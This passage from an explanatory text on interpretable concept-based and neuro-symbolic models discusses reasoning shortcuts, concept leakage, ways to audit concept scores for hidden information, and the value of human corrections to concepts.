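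Simple arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a network has to read handwritten digits, and a rule adds up each pair. Nobody tells the network what the digits are, only whether the sum is right. The training data contain two kinds of pairs:

picture of 4 + picture of 5 = 9

picture of 3 + picture of 2 = 5

The network can read the first two pictures as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and the second two as any that add up to 5, which gives six. That makes 60 ways to get every training sum right, but only one reads all the digits correctly. A network that reads a 3 as 1 and a 2 as 4 gets the sum right (1 + 4 = 5), but if a developer later uses it to multiply the same digits, it will answer 4 instead of 6. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports similar failures in experiments, where concepts that worked for sums failed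 on multiplication and on new digits.

More of the same data would not help, because all 60 readings fit it perfectly, but different data would. If the developer adds pairs in which 4 + 3 = 7, six readings remain. Adding pairs in which 4 + 4 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because the network must then read 4 as 4, which determines the other three digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the problem as a search for all the readings that satisfy the rules, and attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In the driving example, the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

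*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that any hybrid system can learn the wrong concepts if its rules allow them to produce right answers and it is trained only on the answers. Labelling the concepts is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive, and explicit rules are attractive partly because they are supposed to reduce the need for labels.

A readable design makes it easier to spot when a system confuses two concepts. If it labels a picture of a pedestrian "red light", anyone who looks will see the mistake after one or two examples. An ordinary network might confuse the two internally and offer no label to check. Developers lose this advantage if they test only the final decisions, as they would with a black box.

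### Extra information in the concept scores

Even when concepts are labelled, a concept's score can carry more information than its label suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a bird model scores "black wings" at 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wings are black, but the model's final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation "black wings" then omits part of the reason for the answer.

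Developers can test whether a model relies on something besides the presence or absence of the concepts by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final step. If accuracy drops sharply, the model probably does. The test is not conclusive, since some of the detail lost in rounding may be legitimate, such as how black the wings are.

Long lists of concepts can allow a lot of leakage. On ImageNet, the Label-free and Post-hoc models compute 4,589 concept scores from an embedding of 512 numbers. That many scores can in principle pass on everything in the embedding, which would make the concept layer hardly a bottleneck. On birds, the Post-hoc model had the shortest list of the three, with 112 concepts, and was the most accurate on both clean and damaged images. The models differ in other ways too, but a model with a short list can evidently be as accurate as one with a longer list.

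Leakage weakens the simplest audit for bias, reading the list of concepts, because a score for "bone spurs" could still contain information about the hospital. An auditor could check for this by training one small classifier to guess the hospital from the concept scores and another to guess it from concept labels that radiologists assigned by hand. If the first is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, the scores contain information about the hospital that the concepts do not account for.

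Named concepts make this comparison possible. An auditor could also guess the hospital from an ordinary network's internal activity, but would have no list of what that activity should contain, and so no standard for judging how much information about the hospital is too much. Even if the information is there, the model may not use it. To check, the auditor would have to change the concept scores and see whether the diagnoses change, or compare error rates between hospitals.

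### Corrections by people

According to Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that when people correct a model's concepts, the choice of concepts matters far more than the number corrected. For the same number of corrections, a good choice reduced errors about tenfold. A busy doctor could therefore get most of the benefit by checking a few concepts, if the system can point out the right ones.

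Corrections depend on good concept labels. Park and colleagues showed in 2025 that mistakes in the training labels lowered accuracy, made explanations and corrections less useful, and harmed some concepts much more than others. Many newer designs save money by taking concept labels from models trained on images and text, but Debole and colleagues found in 2026 that these labels do not always agree with those of experts. Such a model may therefore apply the label "irregular border" to different images than a doctor would, and a correction that is right by the doctor's definition could make the diagnosis worse.
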